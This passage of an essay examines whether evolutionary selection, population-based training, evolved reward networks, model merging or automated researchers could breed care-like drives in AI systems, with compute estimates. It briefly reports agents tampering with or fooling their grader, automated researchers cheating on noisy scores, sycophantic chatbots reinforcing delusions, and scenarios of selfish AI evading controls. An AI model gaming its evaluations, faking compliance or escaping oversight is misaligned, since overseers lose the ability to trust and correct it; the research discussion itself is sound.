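*Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* describes another experiment on relatedness, in which populations of 100 robots worked in pairs and could not remember the past. In ten runs of 500 generations, robots paired with their own clones evolved to help each other often. Robots paired with unrelated partners became good foragers but actively avoided helping, since they helped less often than they would have by accident if they could not see their partner.

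Waibel and colleagues' experiment is encouraging in one way for someone who wants to breed care. Selection produced robots that shared, even though a robot gained no points by sharing and lost points each time it did. But the researchers had built in the option to share, set the value of sharing, and decided which robots would live together, so the structure of the population favoured altruism. A breeder of AI models would also have to create a population structure that favours altruism, deliberately or by accident.

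### Why parents care, and for whom

Parental care meets Hamilton's condition more easily than almost any other kind of help. Parents and children are closely related and usually in the same place. A meal that an adult can spare may decide whether an infant lives, so the infant often gains far more than the adult loses. Selection can favor this care even if the infant never helps the parent in return.

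Some real animals provide this kind of care even though it harms them. Some long-tailed tits help to feed chicks that are not their own, and Hatchwell, Gullett and Adams (2014), in *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits*, found that helping reduces the helpers' chances of survival.

Taylor-Davies, Hamon and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution*, looked for parental care in a simulation with no fitness score. They placed 2,000 agents with random neural networks on a grid of 10,000 squares where plants grew. Agents lost energy over time and lost more when they acted, gained energy by eating plants, and died when they ran out. An agent with enough energy could produce one offspring, whose network was a slightly mutated copy of its own. It could also feed another agent, giving it a plant's worth of energy and getting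 nothing in return.

An infant started with 65 units of energy. If it acted at every step, it would use 110 units before it was old enough to reproduce, so it had to get at least three plants, worth 20 units each. The researchers made infancy harder by reducing the energy infants got from food, making their attempts to eat fail more often, or slowing their movement. They ran each setting 20 times for 500,000 steps.

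Agents evolved to feed others, and did so more in the runs where being fed extended an infant's life the most. They also fed their own offspring more often than they would have by feeding whichever agent was in front of them. Across all the runs, the benefit to infants accounted for only about 25 per cent of the variation in the amount of feeding and 12 per cent of the variation in how selective it was, both on a logarithmic scale.

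Taylor-Davies and colleagues then removed the signal that told agents which infants were their own. The link between benefit and feeding weakened, and it weakened considerably more when newborns appeared at random places on the grid instead of next to their parents. Much of the apparent devotion to offspring had therefore come from feeding nearby infants, which worked because the nearest infant was usually the agent's own.

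Of the experiments described here, this one comes closest to selection producing care that nobody wrote into a score. The researchers still supplied the ability to feed, the signals that identified infants and offspring, and a world in which infants needed help. The agents also had tiny networks, and their care consisted of a single action.

The experiment also shows why parental care stays narrow. An agent that fed every infant equally would use its energy to raise competitors' offspring, and its own descendants would become rarer. Selection favours care that reaches the helper's relatives, and it favours responding to the cues that usually identify them. Those cues can also prompt care for non-relatives, as when people treat a dog as their child. For a language model, the nearest individual is always the user, so a drive based on closeness would favour the user over everyone else the model's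 answers affect.

### Proposals to give an AI parental care

Some people want to recreate a mother's concern in an artificial agent, study how it works, and then direct it at humans. In one proposed experiment, an agent first earns reward for surviving. A weaker "baby" agent then appears near it, after which the first agent's reward depends entirely on how long the baby lives. If the first agent learns to protect the baby, researchers would look inside its network for the mechanism, test the agent in unfamiliar environments, and try to change whom it protects.

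This proposal is inspired by evolution but doesn't use selection. Gradient descent makes all the changes, and the designers write the baby's welfare into the reward. They hope the agent will come to pursue that reward by wanting the baby to do well. That might be easier for a network to learn than a long list of separate routines, because raising a child requires many different actions in situations that rarely repeat exactly.

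An obvious objection is that a developer, unlike evolution, can reward considerate behaviour directly, without building an artificial world and hoping that care appears in it. A language model is also trained on many descriptions of parents who love their children, and can already imitate such parents on request.

Proponents reply that training on caring behaviour may produce only the behaviour the trainer thought of. An agent might, for example, put its baby in a safe room and guard the only door. A judge looking for affection would see this as neglect, although it may be the best protection available. A drive learned from outcomes in many situations might find solutions like this and keep working where learned gestures would fail.

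The reply is a good argument against rewarding a narrow list of gestures, but it doesn't show that the drive has to emerge by itself. Developers can also reward good outcomes directly and vary the situations. When Jagadeesh and colleagues rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios, the improvement spread to areas they had not trained. Emergence also has risks. An agent rewarded only for keeping a baby alive might learn a general but harmful solution, such as locking the baby in a padded cell for life.

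Another proposal uses the relationship between genes and brains as a model for alignment. Genes cannot specify in advance how an animal should respond to every situation, so natural selection produced brains with many separate drives, such as hunger, fear and attachment to offspring, instead of one overall aim of leaving descendants. Proponents conclude that developers should give AI systems many specific values and be wary of any single overriding objective. They draw design ideas from evolution but do not propose to breed AI systems. They also point out that today's animals descend from rare successes among enormously many failures.

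Critics of the analogy add that parental love does not exactly match what selection favors. Many parents remain devoted to a child who will never have children, although this does nothing to spread their genes. We admire this devotion, but a developer who bred an AI could also get drives that differ from the selection criterion, and could not count on liking the difference.

Another proposal does start with selection. Agents would evolve together in a simulated society, and those that cooperated, acted openly and accepted correction would survive. They would then mature through a series of social settings and moral dilemmas, much as children do. But someone would have to define and measure cooperation and openness, so these values would be part of the fitness measure from the beginning. Selection might then favour agents that only appear cooperative during the test, a risk noted in the proposal.

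Geoffrey Hinton's idea of machines with a mother's care does not depend on selection either. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* discusses two of his claims, that a system's capability and its care can be separated, and that a caring system will not want to switch off its care even if it can. Similarly, a loving mother does not want to stop loving her child, even if that would make her life easier.

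The paper reverses the roles during training. A "mother" network teaches a "child" network to judge what is caring, and the child has to keep that judgement after the mother is gone. If care is just one more reward, a child whose other rewards grow large enough will gain more by switching the mother off. The paper concludes that care has to come from outside the learner's objective, and it describes constructions in which the child's behaviour stays within set limits however large its own reward becomes. The guarantee assumes that the child receives a fixed description of who is in which role. The proof does not cover working out who needs help, which real parents have to do themselves.

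### Would selection make AI systems selfish?

These proposals assume that a designer controls the process. Hendrycks considers what happens if nobody does. AI systems vary, developers copy successful features from one generation to the next, and some systems spread more widely than others. These are the conditions for natural selection, which he expects to favour selfish systems, meaning ones that spread themselves with little regard for people. Suppose one company tells its agents never to break the law, while another tells its own only not to get caught. The second company's agents have more options, so they will sometimes earn more, and other companies will copy them.

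Hendrycks argues that the mechanisms that usually produce altruism will not protect people from this. Reciprocity lasts only as long as we have something to offer. Humans, for example, rarely cooperate with ravens, which have little to offer us. Kinship would make matters worse by leading AI systems to favour one another, since they resemble each other far more than they resemble us. We are more closely related to cows than to AIs, and that kinship has done little for cows. Group selection would favour groups that include people only if people made those groups more successful.

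The point about kinship follows directly from Hamilton's rule, but the prediction of selfishness also depends on a forecast that competition, not human judgement, will decide which systems spread. Hendrycks expects companies to hand over more and more decisions because those that refuse will fall behind. He supports this with arguments and imagined scenarios, not an experiment.

Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that selection pressure makes language models submissive and eager to please rather than selfish. Animals became selfish because they had to compete for food and other resources to stay alive. A language model does nothing to keep itself running, and people keep or discard it according to how useful they find it. Heylighen warns that a chatbot that always agrees can strengthen a user's delusions, and some people have become psychotic or killed themselves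 after such conversations.

Heylighen and Hendrycks disagree partly about who does the copying. Heylighen describes systems that spread because users like them, while Hendrycks describes a future in which AI systems run companies and build their own successors. Both could be right about different periods. Neither process selects for care, even towards the user, because a model can please a user while making his life worse, for example by telling a paranoid man that his neighbours are spying on him.

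More hopefully, selection might lead AI systems to moral rules like ours. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, compares this to sharks and dolphins separately evolving streamlined bodies because both had to move quickly through water. Any social species needs a rule against killing members of its own group, for example, because groups without one tend to die out. AI systems might discover such rules or inherit them from earlier models, as long as they live in a society where cooperation benefits everyone.

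A rule against killing one's own group protects only its members, though, and AI systems that no longer needed people might not count them as members. Sekatskaya also recognises that an advanced system could delete its moral sense. To explain why it might choose not to, she imagines a pill that would stop people from caring about babies. Someone who already cares about babies would refuse it, even for a reward. This argument is close to Hinton's second claim, and like that claim it explains how care might survive in a system that already has it, but not how the system came to care. Sekatskaya adds that AI systems would keep our values only if they truly identified with those values and had rights of their own.

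### What a model of selection predicts

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models the question mathematically. In the model, each copy of an AI system either spends a fraction c of its resources on helping people or uses everything to reproduce. People can reward a copy with extra resources worth a fraction B of what it normally produces. A helpful copy receives this reward with probability s and a selfish one with probability 1 − s. The difference between these probabilities, r = 2s − 1, measures how accurately people aim their rewards.

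If people give these rewards accurately enough, selection favours copies that always help. The condition is

rB ≥ c

This has the same form as Hamilton's rule, with accuracy in place of relatedness. Suppose helping uses 20 per cent of a copy's resources and the reward is worth 30 per cent. If people reward the right copies 90 per cent of the time, r is 0.8 and rB is 0.24, which is more than the 0.2 that helping uses. At 80 per cent, r is 0.6 and rB is 0.18, which is too low. If people reward helpful and selfish copies equally often, selection never favours helping, however large the reward.

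Helping can also survive as insurance against shared failures. Copies of one system have the same weights and equipment, so a single failure can disable all of them. If people then restore mainly the helpful copies, a lineage that includes some will recover better. But this favours only a limited amount of help. Suppose such failures occur in 2 per cent of AI generations and helping uses 10 per cent of a copy's resources. Even if people restore only the helpful copies, selection favours a lineage in which 20 per cent of the copies help. That share falls to zero if people's accuracy in identifying helpful copies drops below about 86 per cent, or if the AI becomes able to restore itself about a fifth as well as people can.

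Lo and Zhao's results follow from their assumptions and are not measurements of existing systems. The model does not represent motives, so "helpful" means only that a copy provides a service that puts it at a disadvantage. But it shows that depending on people is not enough to make AI systems help them. People also have to notice which systems help and favour those.

Saying that care persists could mean that it lasts within each copy of a model or that it lasts across generations. A care-like drive might never fade in any copy that has it, but it would still disappear from later generations if selfish copies reproduced faster.

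### From one user to society

The same arithmetic shows what it would take to widen care beyond the user. Suppose one variant of a model advises the man who wants to clear snow from his drive to push it onto the pavement, which is worth 10 points to him but takes 8 from his neighbour, who uses a wheelchair. Another variant suggests the lawn, which is worth 8 points to him and takes nothing from her. If only the user rates the advice, the pavement variant scores higher, and training copies it.

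If the score also counts the neighbour's welfare, with a weight w, the pavement variant scores 10 − 8w and the lawn variant still scores 8. The lawn variant wins if 8w is greater than 2, so w has to be more than a quarter. This is Hamilton's rule again, with w in place of relatedness, because the user gives up 2 points so that the neighbour can gain 8. Whoever writes the score in a training process chooses this weight, which among animals depends largely on family ties.

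It is easier for a developer to decide how much weight to give other people's welfare than to find out how an AI affects them. People harmed by an AI's advice may never learn what caused the harm. If a piece of advice lowers the welfare of a thousand people by a hundredth of a point each, the total harm is 10 points, but none of them has much reason to report it. Lo and Zhao find a similar problem in their model. Checking which AI systems help people takes effort, while the benefits go to everyone, so each person does better by leaving the work to others. A developer who wanted these people's welfare to count would need someone to investigate on their behalf, such as a panel of raters assigned to represent them.

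Even if the training score included effects on outsiders, it would not determine which models spread after release. The customers who choose a model are mostly its users, and a company gains little by paying for a model that protects strangers. Even a model that benefited all of humanity would gain no advantage over its competitors by doing so, because their developers would share the benefits. Outsiders would need some influence over which models survive. For example, courts could make developers pay for harm to third parties, or a regulator could refuse to approve models that cause too much harm to them.

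Lo and Zhao warn that such controls can backfire if the evaluation is imperfect. Weak penalties don't discourage selfish behaviour, but very strong ones can make faking compliance or escaping the controls a better strategy than complying. They mention an OpenAI evaluation from 2026 in which many of about 1,200 agents' actions were attempts to understand, fool or tamper with the system that graded them. That shows AI agents can behave this way, but not that selection between models caused it. In Lo and Zhao's model, good behaviour established through control also fades once the control ends, unless people keep rewarding it.

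Humans have widened their circle of concern mainly by means other than genetic selection. Hendrycks recounts the philosopher Peter Singer's argument that people first cared about their families and tribes, and later extended compassion to other nations and races. Much of that change happened within a few centuries, too fast for genetic selection to explain, so argument, law and custom probably caused most of it. People recorded many of those arguments, laws and customs in writing, and Heylighen argues that language models absorb human values from the text they learn from. If so, gradient training can start from centuries of argument about what people owe to strangers, while a population of artificial parents and infants would have to start with care within the family.

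## Selecting among gradient-trained models, and what breeding care would cost

A breeder can use both selection and gradients. Natural selection shaped the values of adult animals indirectly, by selecting genomes that built brains which find some experiences rewarding and others unpleasant. Each animal learned the rest during its life. A new father, for example, finds his baby's crying hard to bear and its laughter delightful, and he learns by trial and error how to get less of one and more of the other.

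Two-level search copies this arrangement. An inner loop trains a model by gradients, as developers already do. An outer loop varies something that shapes the training, such as the reward function, settings or data, and keeps the variants that produce the best-scoring models. An evolution strategy applied to a model's parameters has no inner loop. It resembles the evolution of parental care less than its name suggests, because it changes the model directly, which is like changing the adult animal.

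### The dispute over the evolution analogy

Writers on AI often compare gradient descent, which produces a model, to natural selection, which produced the human brain. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Steven Byrnes instead compares the genome to the code that programmers write, learning within a lifetime to training, and an adult's thinking to the trained model. In his comparison, engineers writing the code take the place of natural selection, so nothing inside the training run corresponds to it.

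Byrnes's reason is that automatic search suits algorithms that run quickly and are too complicated for a person to write, such as one that recognises trucks in photographs. A learning algorithm, by contrast, may run for weeks on a supercomputer but is based on a few simple principles. He therefore expects people to write the learning algorithm and reward function themselves and improve both by trial and error, though an outer search might still adjust a few settings.

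Pope (2023) adds an argument about speed in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. The "sharp left turn" is a feared moment when an AI system's abilities improve suddenly and its training in good values stops working, as human abilities once outpaced natural selection. Pope assumes that a brain makes two updates a second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while natural selection makes one small change to the species. For most of history, what each generation learned died with it, until culture let people pass some of it on. Even if only one ten-thousandth survived, culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast as genes.

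On this account, the human leap came from an enormous imbalance between the two levels, and no sensible developer would recreate it by training a model for billions of steps, deleting it and then adjusting one setting. Pope also rejects the idea that humans were trained to leave descendants and then abandoned that goal in the modern world, because someone born today learns from the modern world and is therefore like a new training run rather than an old model in new surroundings.

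Critics reply that other animals pass on learning too. Young songbirds, for example, learn songs from adults. This weakens Pope's historical account but not his point about the size of the imbalance. A more serious objection is that we can learn from a case even after we have explained it. If knowing the mechanism behind an event made the event irrelevant to every process with a different mechanism, hardly any historical comparison would be valid.

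Another version of the analogy compares natural selection to the programmers who write the reward function. Natural selection gave people a taste for sweetness, which worked well when sweetness meant fruit, but their descendants invented ice cream. A developer who writes a reward for kindness could likewise get behavior they didn't expect.

Byrnes and Pope are right about the main point for anyone who wants to breed care. Loving parents are weak evidence that selecting among parameters will produce a loving model, because selection didn't produce loving parents that way. Loving parents are better evidence for searching over reward functions, although the ice cream example applies there too.

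### Population-based training step by step

Population-based training is a practical form of two-level search. Jaderberg and colleagues train between 10 and 80 models in parallel, and each one repeats the same cycle:

1. Gradient descent trains the model for a while with its current settings.
2. The program measures the model's performance on the goal the developer cares about.
3. Once the model has trained long enough since its last change, the program compares it with the others. For game-playing agents, this took one to ten million steps of play.
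4. If the model is in the bottom fifth, it receives the parameters and settings of a random model from the top fifth.
5. The program multiplies each copied setting by 0.8 or 1.2 at random, and training continues.

The models can be trained in parallel, so with enough machines the whole process takes no longer than one training run.

The measurement in step 2 can differ from the objective that gradient descent follows. Jaderberg and colleagues illustrate this with two parameters that both start at 0.9. The true score is 1.2 minus the sum of their squares, so the best score is 1.2, with both at zero. But gradient descent follows a different objective in each worker, so one can reduce only the first parameter and the other only the second. Working alone, each worker brings one parameter to zero, leaves the other at 0.9 and finishes with a score of about 0.4. If the weaker worker copies the stronger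 one every four steps and then slightly changes its direction, they reach the best score.

The gains were smaller in real tasks. Compared with random settings on the same number of machines, average performance rose from 93 to 106 per cent of human level on a set of three-dimensional games, and from 36 to 39 per cent on tasks from StarCraft II. Populations of ten or fewer gave less reliable results, while 20 to 40 were usually enough.

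This suggests that, to shape values, gradient training could use a reward that is easy to compute, while selection used a slower and better measure, such as a panel's judgement of how a model treated people outside the conversation. But if the program varies only learning rates and similar settings, selection can only spread considerate dispositions that gradient training has already produced in at least one model. To shape the drive behind those dispositions, the outer loop has to vary what counts as a reward for the models.

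### Evolving a reward for other players' apples

*Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018) did this with agents in two simple games. In Cleanup, five players earn a point for each apple they collect. Apples grow only if someone leaves the orchard to clean a polluted water supply, which earns nothing. In Harvest, apples grow back only near other apples, so players who pick everything quickly destroy the orchard. In both games, each player does better by being selfish, but a group of selfish players does badly.

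The researchers trained a population of 50 agents, drawing five at a time to play 1,000-step games in 500 parallel arenas. Each agent learned by gradient training from the sum of two rewards: its own points, and an "intrinsic" reward calculated by a small neural network. This network received a running total of each player's recent points, with older points counting for progressively less. It had two hidden units, so by the published formula it contained only 14 adjustable numbers. Evolution set those numbers, and nobody specified whether another player's success should raise, lower or have no effect on an agent's intrinsic reward.

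The results depended on how the researchers organised selection:

| Arrangement | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| No reward network | Total reward near 0 | About 400 |
| Own reward network, random partners | No better | Moderately better |
| Own reward network, similar partners | Very high | Very high |
| One reward network shared by all five players, random partners | Very high | Very high |

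With random partners and separate reward networks, selection favoured agents that earned the most for themselves, and the networks evolved to be selfish. Putting cooperative agents together solved the problem, as we would expect from the conditions for altruism, but only if the agents also had reward networks.

In the shared arrangement, all five players in a game used the same reward network, and the network's fitness was the group's total points. Each player's own parameters still spread according to that player's points. These groups did about as well as agents whose social reward researchers had designed by hand. In Cleanup, the evolved network rewarded players when others earned points. In Harvest, two parts of the network had opposing effects, which Wang and colleagues interpret as a check on players who took too many apples.

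This experiment comes closest to breeding a care-like drive in a system that learns by gradients. Selection produced a motive that nobody had written into the reward function. But in the shared arrangement, the researchers had written the group's welfare into the fitness score, so the motive was a means to a goal that already counted everyone. When similar agents played together, fitness counted only an agent's own points, which is closer to originating a value. The researchers still chose the matching rule, though, which in Cleanup ranked agents by how much time they had spent cleaning.

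The agents also received exact readings of one another's rewards. An AI model would have no such reading for a neighbour who can't get her wheelchair past a pile of snow. The evolved reward stayed on throughout the experiment, so the results don't show whether the agents would have kept helping without it. An animal keeps its reward system for life, but a developer normally removes a language model's reward function when training ends. For the drive to help to persist, gradient training would have to build it into the model's parameters.

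The agents' layers, as Wang and colleagues describe them, add up to somewhat more than 100,000 parameters. A trillion-parameter model has several million times as many.

### The bill for a frontier model

Suppose a breeder repeated the experiment with a frontier language model, testing 30 reward functions in each of 100 generations. The breeder could see a reward function's effect only after training a model with it, so the experiment would take 3,000 inner training runs.

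The research organisation Epoch AI has estimated that training Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took roughly 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Running 3,000 training runs of that size would take 1.5 × 10³⁰ operations. An H100 GPU performing 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 420 billion hours to do this, which would cost more than 800 billion dollars at an assumed two dollars an hour. If the largest training runs grow fivefold each year, a single run will use as many operations as all 3,000 about five years after Grok 4, because 5⁵ is 3,125.

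By then, though, training the frontier model will also take about 3,000 times as much computation. Waiting makes it feasible to breed a model like Grok 4, but breeding the newest model this way always takes 3,000 times the computation of training it once. Breeding would also be slow. If a full training run takes three months, 100 generations take 25 years, even with enough machines to train all 30 variants at once.

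Shorter inner runs reduce the bill in proportion:

| Length of inner run | Operations per run | Operations for 3,000 runs | Equivalent number of full runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full training | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1.5 × 10³⁰ | 3,000 |
| 1 per cent | 5 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁸ | 30 |
| 0.01 per cent | 5 × 10²² | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 0.3 |

If each inner run uses 1 per cent of the computation needed to train a frontier model, the whole search uses as much as training 30 such models, or about two years of growth in training computation. At 0.01 per cent, the search uses less than training one model. In that case, on a cluster that could train the full model in three months, each inner run would last about 13 minutes and all 3,000 would take 27 days, not counting the time to start the runs and score the models.

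A run at 0.01 per cent is long enough to change a model's behaviour. For a dense model with a trillion parameters, it would cover about eight billion tokens of text, or about 2,000 GRPO updates of 4,096 answers each. OpenAI's experiment with documents about well-behaved AI systems, described earlier, used only about 340 million tokens.

These runs take little compute because they all start from the same pretrained model. The breeder can vary how post-training shapes the model's dispositions, but not the pretraining that produced them. A reward function might still strengthen concern for outsiders into a stable habit, but the concern itself would have come from pretraining.

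Population-based training also saves compute, because models inherit their parameters instead of starting again. Training thirty models in parallel takes as much compute as 30 full runs, however many times the program copies one model over another. Since every model keeps what its predecessors learned, the final model's values would reflect a mixture of all the reward functions in its ancestry. To find out what the winning reward function does by itself, a breeder would have to train a fresh model with it.

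Human rating may cost more than computation. Scoring 200 replies from each of the 3,000 models, at a minute per reply, would take human raters 10,000 hours.

### Starting from nothing

The most literal version of breeding would use no human text and have agents evolve minds and drives together. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on AI timelines, written at the foundation Open Philanthropy, included an "evolution anchor", an estimate of the computation performed by all the nervous systems in our evolutionary past. It came to about 10⁴¹ operations, 200 trillion times the estimated training compute of Grok 4. A billion H100 chips would take about three billion years to perform that many operations.

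That figure measures how much computation natural selection used, not how much a designer would need. In *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom point out that natural selection wasn't directed at producing intelligence and was wasteful, so engineers might need far less computation. But simulating the nervous systems would be pointless without also simulating a world for the animals to live in, which takes additional computation.

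Shulman and Bostrom also describe an observation selection effect: observers exist only on planets where intelligence evolved. Even if it evolves on only one suitable planet in a billion billion, the inhabitants of that planet will find that every necessary step happened in their past. Repeating our history might therefore fail to produce intelligence nearly every time, and the computation needed for one success could be far above 10⁴¹.

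This caveat applies less to care than to intelligence. Parental care evolved separately in many lineages that did not lead to us, including some insects and fish, so our existence doesn't explain why we find it in them. Selection may produce simple care fairly easily once animals exist, and the infant feeding in the simulation by Taylor-Davies and colleagues is consistent with this. Care for another species, guided by an understanding of what its members need, is much rarer, and 10⁴¹ operations of evolution would not guarantee it.

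### Choosing among seeds and checkpoints

A developer can apply selection with much less compute than evolutionary search needs by training several models with gradients and keeping the kindest. Models trained identically except for the random seed, which sets details such as the order of the examples, can end up with somewhat different dispositions. The developer can also select among checkpoints, the versions of a model saved during a single run, which takes almost no extra compute because they already exist.

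Selection helps more when the models vary more and the developer can measure their differences more accurately. Suppose ten models have true scores for considerateness with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the test's error has the same standard deviation. On average, the model with the highest measured score will appear to be about 4.4 points above the mean, but its true score will be only half that far above it. Testing more models brings diminishing returns. Even with a perfect test, the best of ten models is typically 1.5 standard deviations above average, and the best of a thousand is only 3.2 above.

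Selecting among trained models can't create a drive that none of them has. If gradient training produced ten models that all please the user at the neighbour's expense, the best the developer can do is keep the one that does so least. Selection is more useful when training doesn't determine the motive, for example because every demonstration fits both concern for outsiders and a wish for approval. Training runs with different random seeds might then produce models with different motives, and the developer could tell them apart using good held-out conversations.

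### Merging models

Model merging makes a new model by combining the parameters of existing ones, without further gradient training. In its simplest form, it starts from a shared ancestor and adds a weighted share of how much each descendant's parameters changed in training. Suppose a parameter was 2.0 in the ancestor, 2.3 in a model trained on Japanese and 1.9 in a model trained on mathematics. With both weights at 0.6, the merged value is 2.0 + 0.6 × 0.3 − 0.6 × 0.1, or 2.12.

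In *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, Akiba, Shing and colleagues (2024) used evolution to choose the weights. They merged a Japanese model with two English mathematics models, all descended from the seven-billion-parameter Mistral-7B. Their merging method also discards some of each model's changes and resolves conflicts where training moved a parameter in opposite directions in different models. For each model, the search adjusted a weight and the share of changes to keep, six numbers in all. It tried 1,000 combinations and scored each on 1,069 mathematics problems translated into Japanese.

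On 250 new problems, the three original models scored 9.6, 18.4 and 30.0 per cent, and the merged model scored 52.0. The same merging method with standard settings reached 35.2 per cent. Fine-tuning one of the original models on the same 1,069 problems reached 43.2 per cent at best and usually damaged general ability in Japanese, which merging improved. With only 250 test problems, these scores could easily be off by a few points, but the merged model's advantage over the originals is far too large to be chance.

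*Model Merging* (2026) notes that most of the work goes into testing candidates. When the search adjusts only mixing weights, Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to predict which settings to try next, produces merges of competitive quality with markedly fewer tests, according to *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026). The case for evolution is stronger when the search rearranges whole layers. Akiba and colleagues also evolved the order in which text passes through layers from two models. This method scored 36.4 per cent alone and 55.2 per cent when combined with the parameter merge.

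The merged model solved some problems that none of its sources could, because it could both understand the Japanese and do the mathematics. Something similar might happen with values. Merging a considerate model with one that knows a lot about medicines could produce a model that gently warns a user about a dangerous drug combination, even if neither source did. The merged model would have a new ability to act on concern, but the concern would have come from the considerate model, which got it from gradient training.

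Merging can also lose a value. If the score covers only medical accuracy, the search may reduce the considerate model's weight to almost nothing. *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion* (Abrantes, Lange and Tang, 2025) describes a way to preserve variety in an evolving population of models, based on competition for resources in nature. Such a population might keep a model that was unusually good with bereaved people despite a mediocre average score, but only if the test included bereaved people.

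### Guided search instead of blind variation

In all these methods, the program changes numbers mostly at random, and selection removes the failures. A researcher instead reads about previous attempts, guesses why one failed and tries something likely to work. AI systems can now do this too, which makes the outer loop much more efficient.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had copies of Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten kinds of misconduct, including deception, flattery and power seeking, in models of about two to seven billion parameters. Five automated researchers worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one GPU, received a score and posted the result for the others to build on. They were not allowed to copy the behaviour of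 a stronger model or use the test questions.

For all ten problems, the leading method improved results on a test the automated researchers had never seen. Anthropic reports that for deception, the automated researchers closed 85 per cent of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while human researchers closed 20 per cent. The human result came from single proposals that the researchers could not test and revise. Chen and colleagues also warn that the automated result is exaggerated because it is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores.

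This process has the features of selection: methods vary, the better ones are imitated more, and later methods inherit code from earlier ones. But the variation is far from random. In the work on flattery, 98 per cent of the methods trained the model on its own non-flattering answers, building on a published approach. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature review, the share of the gap closed fell from 29 to 21 per cent. When they stopped the automated researchers from reading one another's results, it fell from 23 to 17 per cent. They ran each condition only once and did not compare the system with random mutation, so these figures only suggest how much guidance contributes.

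About 150 half-hour runs take 75 GPU-hours of training per problem. A blind search with 3,000 runs would take 1,500 GPU-hours, which is also feasible for models this small. Guidance matters more as inner runs get longer, because a developer who has compute for only 50 of them can't waste 40 on random changes.

The speed of the outer loop also makes part of Pope's argument look dated. In 2023 he wrote that developers spent little on repeated training runs to improve the training process itself. Automated researchers now make such runs routine, although the inner loop still makes far fewer than a billion updates for each change to the outer loop.

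Guided search is efficient, but it has mainly been shown to raise scores on benchmarks that people have already written. Chen and colleagues found that improving a single benchmark did not produce a general change in behaviour, so they used three to five for each problem. They have not tested whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, as a care-like drive would have to. They also found cheating in 2.4 per cent of attempts. Most of these attempts resubmitted an unchanged method that might score higher by chance, which selection on noisy measurements encourages.

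Care would also be harder to search for than deception, because it has no agreed benchmark. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that alignment research includes many tasks that people find hard to judge, and that automated work on them could contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. An automated researcher might present a convincing method for making a model caring, with excellent scores, when the method had only taught the model to sound concerned.

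### Evolving principles and training data

The outer loop can also vary text. A page of written principles is perhaps the closest thing a language model has to a genome, since it is short, easy to copy and alter, and affects behavior only through training. A breeder could start with 30 versions, train a separate model on documents about each one, keep the versions whose models behaved best, and have another model rewrite them. Unlike the 14 numbers in a reward network, a winning page would be readable, so the breeder could check whether it prescribes concern or only sympathetic phrases.

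Such a search could find a principle the breeder had not thought of. If one version included "consider who will have to clear up afterwards" and the models trained on it treated outsiders better, that sentence would spread. But the model that rewrote the principles would have drawn the idea from human writing, and gradient training would have turned it into a disposition. The results of Baines and colleagues also suggest caution, since a few contrary examples made a model stop following a charter it still endorsed.

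Chen and colleagues searched over training data for a much larger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. They had Claude Sonnet 5 design data to correct all ten kinds of misconduct in the model, and it tested more than 50 datasets in about 60 hours. The best dataset contained only about 2,400 examples and brought the model to 65 per cent on an automated audit of its conduct, compared with 72 per cent for the released version. The early version had already learned from some data about good conduct, so the 2,400 examples may have worked mostly by strengthening dispositions it already had. The result is still encouraging about the compute required, because it shows that an outer loop can run on a model near the frontier if each inner run is short enough.

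### Searching on small models

A developer who can't afford 3,000 large training runs could search with small models and then use the best training recipe once, at full size. Companies already use small models to predict some properties of large ones. OpenAI's GPT-4 report, which Pope quotes, describes predicting aspects of the model's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computation.

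Researchers have transferred recipes for conduct across smaller increases in model size. The methods that Chen and colleagues tested still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large as those used in the search. If developers increase training text in proportion to a model's size, computation grows with the square of the size, so an inner run that uses 0.01 per cent of the full run's computation means a model 100 times smaller. Nobody has shown that a recipe for good conduct still works when the model is made 100 times larger.

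A reward function that works on a small model may not work on a larger one. Prediction error falls smoothly as models grow, but a disposition may depend on understanding that a small model lacks. For example, a small model may recommend pushing snow onto the pavement because it hasn't worked out that a neighbour in a wheelchair needs to get past. A reward function that corrects this would teach the model to notice the problem. A larger model that already notices would need to learn to let the neighbour's difficulty change its advice, even when the user would prefer to put the snow on the pavement.
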